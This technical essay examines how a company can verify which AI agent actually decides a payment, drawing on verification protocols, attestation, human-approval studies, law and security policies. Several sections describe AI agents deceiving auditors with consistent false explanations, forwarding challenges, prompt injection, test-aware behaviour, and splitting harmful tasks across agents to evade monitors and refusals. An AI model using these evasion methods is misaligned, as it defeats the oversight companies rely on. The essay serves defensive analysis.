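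In the first experiment, the kernel could interpret everything in the grid. The agents committed to the facts behind each move and to what they would have done if those facts had been different. The kernel then changed the facts and replayed the decision. The honest agent passed every time and the naive impostor never did. *A Note on Verifiable Causal Agency*, about the first prototype, attributes this kind of failure to the difficulty of simulating two consistent worlds at once, which an impostor has to do to lie.

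The second experiment removed the kernel's knowledge of the grid. Each agent supplied a list of numbers, called factors, and a replay model, meaning a formula that should reproduce its action from them. *Minimal Causal Interfaces* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{action}=\arg\max(Wf)$$

so each possible action gets a weighted sum of the factors as its score, and the highest score wins. Both impostors failed as long as a fixed calculation derived the factors from the grid. When the agents could supply any factors they liked, the coherent impostor passed. Its factors and formula fitted each other perfectly and had nothing to do with how it chose its moves.

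The third experiment added a fresh random number, or salt, at every step. The agents had to fix the replay model before the first salt, then compute each step's factors from the grid and the salt and commit to them immediately. The kernel later repeated the calculation. The coherent impostor still passed the consistency check, but its factors didn't match the kernel's.

| What the kernel could check | Honest agent | Naive impostor | Coherent impostor |
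|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Passed | Failed | No result given |
| Factors derived from the grid | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Factors of the agent's own choosing | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Factors that include a salt | Passed | Failed | Failed |

The negative result in the third row is probably the most useful. It means that an agent that deliberately keeps its explanations consistent can fool an auditor who checks them only for consistency.

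The positive result is much narrower because it comes from a small, deterministic world with a fixed way of computing factors and a linear replay model. Nobody knows how to reduce a language model's reading of an email thread to a weighted sum of a few numbers. *Anchored Minimal Causal Interfaces* (2025) leaves open whether the result extends to learned, non-linear decisions and whether an adversary could learn to pass the anchored test while remaining divided.

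In the toy case, the supplier's agent can do that simply by writing the rule in step 1 and giving holding a score of zero. Every later payment then passes, because the test establishes that the actions follow the committed rule, whoever wrote it. A verifier that has the facts and the rule could also work out the answer itself. So a company that can write its rule down this precisely should let the gate apply it, and the agent's explanation then hardly matters.

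### Prepared answers and forwarded anchors

For decisions too complicated to recompute, *Axionic Agency VI.2* suggests that the agent commit to a whole log and let the anchor pick which entries the verifier opens. Suppose the log has 20 entries and the verifier opens five, checking that each one follows from the entry before it. If ten entries don't follow, the chance of missing them all is

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}\approx 1.6\%$$

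If only one entry is false, the verifier misses it 75% of the time, and one false entry is enough to hide that the approval came from the supplier's agent.

An impostor can also prepare many histories in advance, commit to all of them with one hash, and reveal whichever fits the anchor. The basic protocol doesn't prevent this in general. A longer anchor is little help when there are few possible answers, and the payments agent has only two, pay or hold. *Axionic Agency VI.2* recommends the method mainly for long outputs such as code and plans, and regards it as a supplement for simple classifications. A stronger variant makes the agent do a long chain of work that can't run in parallel, which limits how many alternatives it can prepare. That work has to be part of the decision, or one process could do it while another decides.

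But even a calculation done honestly and on time may have been done by another component. Just as a holder can relay a challenge to a hardware key, the payments agent can forward the anchor and everything it has committed to to the supplier's agent, then pass on the output and evidence it gets back. Checking the contents of those messages can't reveal this. McFadzean's list of adversaries includes such a front end, and the notes say that delegation breaks the continuity of the commitment, but they don't explain how a verifier would notice.

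*Anchored Causal Verification* (2025) claims only that an output came after the anchor and depended on it. This is useful because it rules out a replayed approval and makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards. The method shows the company when the answer was computed, but not which component computed it.

### What attestation and inference proofs identify

Remote attestation identifies the program that a processor loaded. Its signed report can include the verifier's own nonce so that nobody can reuse an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes. But according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a known hash is reassuring only if the verifier can trace it to audited source code.

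If the approved program contains a line that queries the supplier's agent and acts on the answer, attestation will still correctly confirm that the approved program is running.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor checks an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), as well as its program. It compares them with the approved versions just before the agent runs, and refuses the request if any differ. The design exists only as a simulation, and it doesn't recheck agents that the request reaches later in another office or organisation, where the supplier's agent would be. The AEGIS system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead attests an agent's observed actions, by checking them against limits derived from the agent's authorised job. A payment that someone else chose would pass if it stayed within those limits.

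Cryptographic proofs of inference get closer to the decision. The company running a model first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can then prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with those weights turned a particular input into a particular output. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, point out that the proof ties the output to the committed weights and not to any outside reference model. The payments company would therefore have to establish separately that the commitment belongs to the model it approved.

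These proofs are also slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023. Each pass produces one token, roughly a word. If the model's whole answer is "pay", a 13-minute proof is bearable for an invoice due in weeks, but if the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the proof would take about 18 days. Some methods need less computation, such as SVIP, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as attesting that a specific model produced a specific output.

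| Evidence | What it identifies | Who might still be deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to an anchor | Some process that had the anchor and the committed material | A back end that received both |
| Remote attestation | The program that the processor loaded | A service that the program consults |
| Checks on model, tools and system prompt | The approved build of one agent | Whoever writes its messages, or an agent further along |
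| Attested behaviour | Actions that fit the job | Whoever chose among the permitted actions |
| Proof of inference | The weights that turned this input into this output | Whoever wrote the input or supplied the weights |

Suppose the company has all of this evidence for one payment, so it knows that the approved model received a certain text and output "pay". The text included a message from the supplier's agent that the invoice was in order. If the model always outputs "pay" after such a message, the supplier's agent is making the decision, even though all of the evidence is valid.

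To find out, the company has to know what the model would have done if the message had said the opposite. It can test this by rerunning the model on 200 past invoices with the supplier's advice reversed and everything else unchanged. If the model's decision changes in 190 cases, the advice determines the decision, but if it changes in only ten, other factors mostly do. This resembles the first gridworld experiment, except that it uses only the agent's choices and not its explanations.

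A model that recognises the test may behave differently during it, and the result covers only the kinds of invoice and advice that the company tried. The test also detects only the influences that somebody thought to vary. But it is much better evidence of which component decides than any signature, and software is easy to rerun.

### The gate that approves everything

P2′ doesn't require such a test, so a gate that approves every order can satisfy it even when the supplier's agent chooses all the payments. Non-delegable authority seems to lose most of its point if it permits this.

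McFadzean replies in *Axionic Agency VI.4* that P2′ guarantees structural accountability, not epistemic independence. Acts can get their authority only through the gate, so the gate remains the accountable author of what it approves, however poor its judgement. *Authority Without Delegation* adds that a system may defer too much or make catastrophic mistakes, but the failures still belong to it.

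The reply acknowledges the limits of P2′, and the remaining guarantee is useful in practice. After a fraud, the company knows that the order went through the gate and which rules the gate applied, and it can change those rules in one place.

But "accountable" overstates what P2′ provides, which is traceability. The company can't sue the gate, dismiss it or give it a reason to be more careful next time. Accountability in the usual sense has to fall on the people who wrote the gate's rules or chose to run it without any. The notes on *Authority Without Delegation* also leave open the minimum criteria for "authorisation", and without them, whether a gate is more than a rubber stamp depends on how the company configures it.

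A human official may also approve another's work without serious independent thought. A review on the legal site Jotwell discusses an article by Adam Samaha about this practice, which the reviewer calls pervasive. The review's example is DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In the reviewer's account, DOGE had no authority to end programmes itself and needed approval from a body that did.

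### What the law means by non-delegable

The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means "a delegate cannot delegate". When a statute gives a power to a particular person or body, courts presume that only that person or body may exercise it, unless the statute allows otherwise. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), an English court held that a suspension of dock workers was invalid because the board with the power to discipline them had left the decision to its port manager.

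A decision can be unlawful even if the right person signs it. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company had applied to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused, following his policy of not releasing such land if the agriculture minister objected. The right department issued the decision in the right minister's name, but the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. The housing minister was entitled to hear the objection, but he couldn't treat it as decisive.

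A non-delegable duty concerns who is responsible for the result. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil had suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty of care was non-delegable, so the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent. The council could still leave the teaching and all the decisions at the poolside to the contractors.

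McFadzean's reply gives the payments company something like the duty in *Woodland*, since an identifiable component is responsible for every payment, wherever the idea came from. But readers told that authority is non-delegable will probably expect the rule in *Lavender*, and the gate that approves everything fails that rule even though it meets the *Woodland* standard.

The law doesn't always require the second standard either. Under a principle from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), British civil servants routinely make decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could make them all and the minister still answers to Parliament. A company could reasonably treat small invoices the same way. For the few payments where it wants a particular person's judgement, it needs evidence that the person is actually judging them.

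### Do human approvers decide?

Many companies respond to the rubber-stamp problem by asking a person to approve important actions. In *The Interposition Problem*, a personal contribution to a European Commission discussion platform, Valente (2026) warns that this can become "agency laundering", in which the user formally authorises an act that the agent has effectively decided. To detect this, he suggests looking for long runs of very fast approvals and for approval rates that barely differ between minor and serious actions.

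People who work with agents every day show signs of this. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or the amount of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

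These figures suggest that people often don't look. Two experiments measured what happens when they do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model let some actions through and passed on the rest, including all seven that went too far. The last group first wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The table gives the share of prompts about unrequested actions that people approved:

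| Unrequested action | Every action needs approval | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules approved the most. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed nearly every decision. A person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

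The comparison between groups isn't clean, because people with their own rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Approval also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a traveller may be glad that the assistant called the airport. The people who had to approve everything did exercise some judgement, as they accepted the phone call four times as often as the public post. But they spent an average of only eight seconds on each action.

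In the other experiment, the unsafe requests broke an explicit restriction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction makes it copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Each of four groups of 20 used a different approval screen:

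| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who merely rubber-stamped requests would approve unsafe and legitimate ones equally often. With the short description, the gap between the two approval rates was 37 points, so these reviewers weren't just rubber-stamping, but they still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. With the best screen, which stated in one place what the file contained and where it was going, the gap was 62 points. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from arranging those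 facts was 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so this gain may not be real.

At a real company, far fewer than half of the requests would be malicious. If ten in 1,000 were unsafe and the same rates applied, reviewers with the short description would let through five or six of them and refuse about 80 legitimate requests. With the best screen, they would let through two or three and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. But the rates would probably change. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, because someone who has approved 99 harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one as carefully.

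Better screens also didn't help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the full log or the best screen.

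## Can several agents do in permitted pieces what none may do alone?

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, human reviewers did worst when a violation depended on several earlier steps. Automatic checks have the same weakness, because most examine one agent, one grant or one action at a time. The simplest failure can happen without an attacker, when actions that are each permitted add up to a total that is not.

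### Ten limits of €50,000

Suppose the payments agent may spend €50,000 a day and creates ten sub-agents. If the only rule is that no sub-agent's budget may exceed its parent's, each can have a limit of €50,000. Every grant obeys the rule, yet together the ten can spend €500,000 a day. If each of them creates ten more, those hundred can spend €5 million a day.

A conserved budget limits the sum instead. If the parent starts with $b$, keeps $b_0$ for itself and gives its children $b_1,\dots,b_n$, then

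$$b_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\le b$$

A payments agent that keeps €10,000 could then give ten sub-agents at most €4,000 each.

AgentCap's delegation rule, $b'\le b$, applies to each child token separately, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no counter that sibling tokens share. Under the published rules, a supervisor could delegate its token for a single transfer to ten workers and so enable ten transfers, if all ten happened before the original token expired. An implementation could add a shared counter without breaking these rules. It should also count euros, because AgentCap's budgets count only calls, and a single call can move any amount that the other checks allow.

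The problem is older than AI agents. *Security Policies as Membranes in Systems for Global Computing* gives the example of a mail server that lets each visiting program send at most $K$ messages. Two programs can send $2K$ between them without breaking that limit, and a check that examines each program on entry can't express a limit on the group.

Recent agent systems differ in whether they limit the total allocated across agents. Zhu and Wang (2026) report in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the Agent Contracts framework requires child agents' combined allocations to fit within their parent's. AIP, a protocol for agent identity, puts a spending limit in each token but leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents.

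### Refunds that come too early

Conserving the budget at the moment of delegation isn't enough if messages can get lost. Zhu and Wang give this example:

1. A coordinator may make two payments. It gives one to worker A and one to worker B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment order, but the reply gets lost.
4. The coordinator concludes that A has failed and takes back its unused payment.
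5. B spends the refunded payment, and then A's original order goes through.

The allocations added up at every step, yet three payments went out on a permission for two. Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep A's payment charged to the budget until somebody knows what happened to it. Their ledger puts every unit of budget in exactly one of six categories:

$$\text{Available}+\text{In transit}+\text{Reserved}+\text{Quarantined}+\text{Committed}+\text{Forfeited}=\text{Issued}$$

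A's payment would go into quarantine and become available again only with authoritative proof that the bank didn't make the payment and no longer can. If no such proof ever arrives, the company may have to write the unit off, so it loses some spending power but can't overspend. If a worker receives two references to the same unit from different branches of the system, the ledger counts them as one unit.

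Zhu and Wang prove that the limit holds, assuming among other things that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces their rules. They tested the design with simulated crashes and lost messages, but not with a real payment provider.

A company with one gate in front of one bank has a simpler option. The gate keeps a running total for the day and adds each order's amount when it signs the order. The number of sub-agents and what their tokens allow then make no difference. This works because sums of money can be added up. Most permissions can't be, and two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

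### Two safe agents, one unsafe pair

Suppose the payments agent pays any invoice that matches a supplier record and a purchase order. The company can choose between two versions of the invoice reader, one that can add new suppliers and one that can't. It also has two versions of the purchasing agent, one that can raise orders and one that can only look them up. An attacker who controls both agents wants to invent a supplier and have the company pay it:

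| | Purchasing agent can raise orders | Purchasing agent can only look them up |
|---|---|---|
| Reader can add suppliers | Attack works | No order for the new supplier |
| Reader can't add suppliers | No such supplier | Neither |

Suppose the security team wants a list of approved agents, such that any combination of agents on the list is safe. The top-right and bottom-left pairs are both safe, so the members of both pairs should be on the list. But then the list includes the reader that can add suppliers and the purchasing agent that can raise orders, so it allows the one dangerous combination. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses this form of argument to prove that the safety of a system can't follow from the safety of its individual agents.

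*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reduces the problem to two agents, three abilities, and a rule that two of the abilities together produce the third. A diagram whose arrows each link one ability to another can't represent that rule. An arrow from "add suppliers" to "pay a fraudster" would wrongly imply that an agent with the first ability could do the second alone, while leaving the arrow out would omit the danger of combining the two abilities. The proof shows only that testing components separately can't guarantee a safe whole, not how often real combinations are dangerous. A designer can remove the danger in this example by having a person approve new suppliers.

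Agents can also exceed a user's limit together even when none of them holds a dangerous permission. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a traveller who asks for a morning economy flight under $250. One agent checks the time, and a second checks the class and picks a $235 ticket. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, so the traveller pays $263. Each step looked acceptable on its own, but no component checked the final charge against the original instruction.

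### Rules that remember

Financial firms had to deal with dangerous combinations long before AI agents. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised the rule that an analyst with inside information about one company may not advise its competitor. They group files by company, and competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. Let $x$ be the class of a file and $y$ its company. A user may open file $r$ only if, for every file $c$ they have already opened,

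$$x_c\ne x_r\quad\text{or}\quad y_c=y_r$$

A new analyst may open any company's files. Once they have opened Oil Company A's, they may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because what an analyst may open depends on what they have already opened. The system therefore has to keep a record of who has opened what.

Two analysts can still defeat the rule. One copies Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's files, where the other, who works for Bank A and Oil Company B, reads them. Brewer and Nash added a restriction on writing to prevent this. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that the restriction would stop anyone who had read two companies' files from writing anything. He proposed applying the strict rule to each running program and the looser one to the person, who could then work for the bank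 and the oil company in separate sessions.

Both versions require the system to know which programs belong to which person. Brewer and Nash warned that if the system treats each combination of user and process as a separate user, one person can reach both oil companies' data through different processes. Sandhu assumed that everyone has exactly one identity and noted that only administrative controls can ensure it. Agent systems often treat one user's processes as separate users, as Brewer and Nash warned. An orchestrator that starts a sub-agent for each client, with a new identity and an empty history, can collect every competitor's secrets.

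Separation of duty applies the same idea to actions. In its static form, no agent ever holds both permissions, so the agent that adds suppliers can never raise orders. The dynamic form lets an agent do both kinds of work but not for the same supplier, so the system must record which agent added each supplier. Neither form helps much if both agents take instructions from the same orchestrator.

A policy can also forbid certain permissions from being held together. AgentCap does this, and its analyser checks every pair of permissions before deployment. For the banking policy, it classified 55 pairs among 11 permissions and found nine that the policy prohibits. For a customer-service policy, it showed that conflicting rules made it impossible ever to delete a customer, which few people would notice by reading the rules. But AgentCap turns a ban on holding three groups of permissions together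 into a ban on holding any two of them together, which may rule out harmless work.

AgentCap's bans apply only within one session, so an attacker who can use two sessions could hold half of a forbidden combination in each. A ban on holding two permissions at once also may not stop an agent from using one, letting it expire and then requesting the other. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain keeps more history, maintaining totals for a whole session, including irreversible effects and combinations across domains, and checking them before every action. It too would need some way to connect separate sessions.

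| Rule | What the system must remember | Who must count as one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wall | Whose files each user has opened | Every process and sub-agent that works for the user |
| Separation of duty | Who took each earlier step | Agents under the same control |
| Forbidden combination | Permissions held now, and preferably earlier ones | Every session that serves the same purpose |

Ownership doesn't determine which agents count as one party. The invoice reader and the purchasing agent may have different managers, separate credentials and no contact with each other. If both read the same malicious PDF, its author controls both agents' parts of the combined action.

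### What a monitor can enforce from where it stands

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. The policy must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
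3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies like this are called safety properties, a technical term for requirements that some specified bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to record only whether a read has occurred. No monitor of this kind can guarantee that a seller delivers after the customer has paid, because it can stop the seller from doing anything else but can't force the delivery.

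Rules based on past access are enforceable in principle, as Basin et al. (2012) note in restating Schneider's result. A monitor that saw every access could therefore enforce the Chinese Wall. With agents, though, a monitor often sees only some of the accesses. Schneider doesn't analyse that case, but his example can be extended to it. Suppose agent A can read the file, agent B can send messages outside, and each has its own monitor, which sees only that agent's reads and sends.

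1. The company wants to allow runs in which A reads the file and B sends nothing, so A's monitor must permit the read.
2. It also wants to allow runs in which A doesn't read the file and B sends a message, so B's monitor must permit the message.
3. In a harmful run, A reads the file, passes the contents to B, and B sends them out. Each monitor sees exactly what it saw in a permitted run, so neither intervenes.

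Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help. Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce only the combined policies that each enforces alone. To stop the leak, at least one of the two monitors would have to apply a stricter rule, such as never letting B send anything. A stricter rule still blocks everything the original rule blocked, but it can also block legitimate actions, and the strictest possible rule stops every program from running.

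Schneider recommends separate monitors where all the events relevant to a rule occur in one component, because this reduces communication and the number of components that have to be trusted. The daily spending limit meets this condition, since every payment passes through the gate. The rule against inventing a supplier and then paying it meets it only if the gate also receives information on who added the supplier and who raised the order.

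A system can keep the necessary history with the work as it passes between agents. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), checks which model call produced a message, which exchange between agents led to an action, and which approvals the action depends on. In the example, such a monitor could trace B's message to an exchange with an agent that had read the file, and refuse it. This requires both agents to be inside the system that keeps the record, and it wouldn't catch messages sent through a covert channel.

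A monitor also needs a rule for deciding what is harmful, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list all harmful intentions in advance. Developers therefore often ask a language model to judge whether a request is harmful, and researchers have tested how well this works when someone has split the task into parts.

### Experiments with divided tasks

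Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that testing models one at a time can miss ways to misuse them together. They combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. The pair produced harmful results, including vulnerable code and manipulative posts, at much higher rates than either model alone. The capable model could contribute without producing anything malicious itself.

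Later work moved from text to agents that use tools. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark of 253 harmful office and software tasks, more than a fifth of them financial crime. Each divides into about six subtasks. Leading agents refused the whole tasks at high rates and the divided versions much less often. Three models designed to detect harmful requests judged about 97% of the subtasks harmless when they saw them singly. If these judgements were independent, the chance of flagging at least one of six subtasks would be

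$$1-0.97^6\approx 17\%$$

Kothamasu and colleagues chose tasks that divide well, so their results don't show what share of all harmful tasks an attacker could divide. But the results suggest that listing forbidden combinations in advance has limits. The benchmark draws on 335 individually neutral actions, which form about 56,000 pairs, 6.2 million sets of three and 1.9 trillion sets of six.

The clearest evidence about models that see only part of a task comes from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). A standard monitor caught nearly all attacks whose steps were divided but stayed within one agent's context, with few false alarms. It caught only about 20% when the steps were spread over separate contexts and accounts. A weaker model solved none of the hard security tasks alone, but it solved 36.7% to 40% of them by directing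 a stronger model that never saw the whole task. The monitor was a small model from 2025, and a better one might notice more, though no model can recognise a pattern from one part if it never receives the others.

Brown and colleagues recount a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers targeted thirty organisations by splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent and giving them to Claude Code. Anthropic identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

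An agent that sees all the pieces of a harmful task may still fail to connect them. *SEAM* (2026) tested single agents on computer tasks in which each screen was harmless and only the combination was harmful. General-purpose open-weight and flagship agents carried out the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the configuration. When the user stated the harm in a sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Five proprietary models stayed at or below 3.6%, though three of them also left much of the harmless work undone. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that dividing a task among several agents made a model more likely to carry out a harmful objective it would otherwise refuse, even when the user's instructions were benign.

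These experiments measure whether models recognise harm, not whether a permission system prevents it. The results should worry a company that relies on each agent to refuse suspicious work. They matter less for a gate with fixed rules, which doesn't need information about the attacker's purpose if it has the relevant facts about each step.

### What a system-wide monitor costs

Brown and colleagues also built a monitor that works across accounts. It groups similar activity from different users and passes a group to a language model only when enough weak signs of misuse have accumulated. It caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, though its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Grouping by similarity partly solves the identity problem, because an attacker can open new accounts more easily than make related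 tasks look unrelated.

Delay is therefore a fairly weak objection to such a monitor, and false alarms are a more serious one. One of the tests mixed 272 attack conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. A monitor that flagged 5% of the harmless conversations would raise 1,360 false alarms, five times the number of attack conversations.

A system-wide monitor can also become a single point of failure. If every action needs its approval, an outage stops all the agents, and an attacker who takes it over can approve anything. Adding a backup brings back the problem of keeping two histories consistent. A monitor that reads every agent's context also creates a privacy risk, because it collects customers' messages, salaries and trade secrets in one place. The company may have no right to read some of the context it needs. *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that agents may belong to different parties, each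 with its own safety mechanisms. The supplier is unlikely to give the payments company its agent's full history.

The payments company knows which outcome it most wants to prevent, so it can keep a much smaller record than a model that reads everything, which makes sense for a provider that has millions of anonymous users and can't predict what an attack will look like. The gate needs a record of which agent added each new supplier, which agent raised the first order, which orchestrator started those agents and which outside documents they had read. If the same orchestrator started both agents, or both had read the same document, the gate can hold the payment until someone telephones the supplier on a number from an independent source.

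This record contains no conversations, and an outage would delay only first payments to new suppliers. The record wouldn't help if the attacker sent the two agents different forged documents that nobody could trace to the same sender. The telephone call would still catch the fraud if the company made it for every new supplier.
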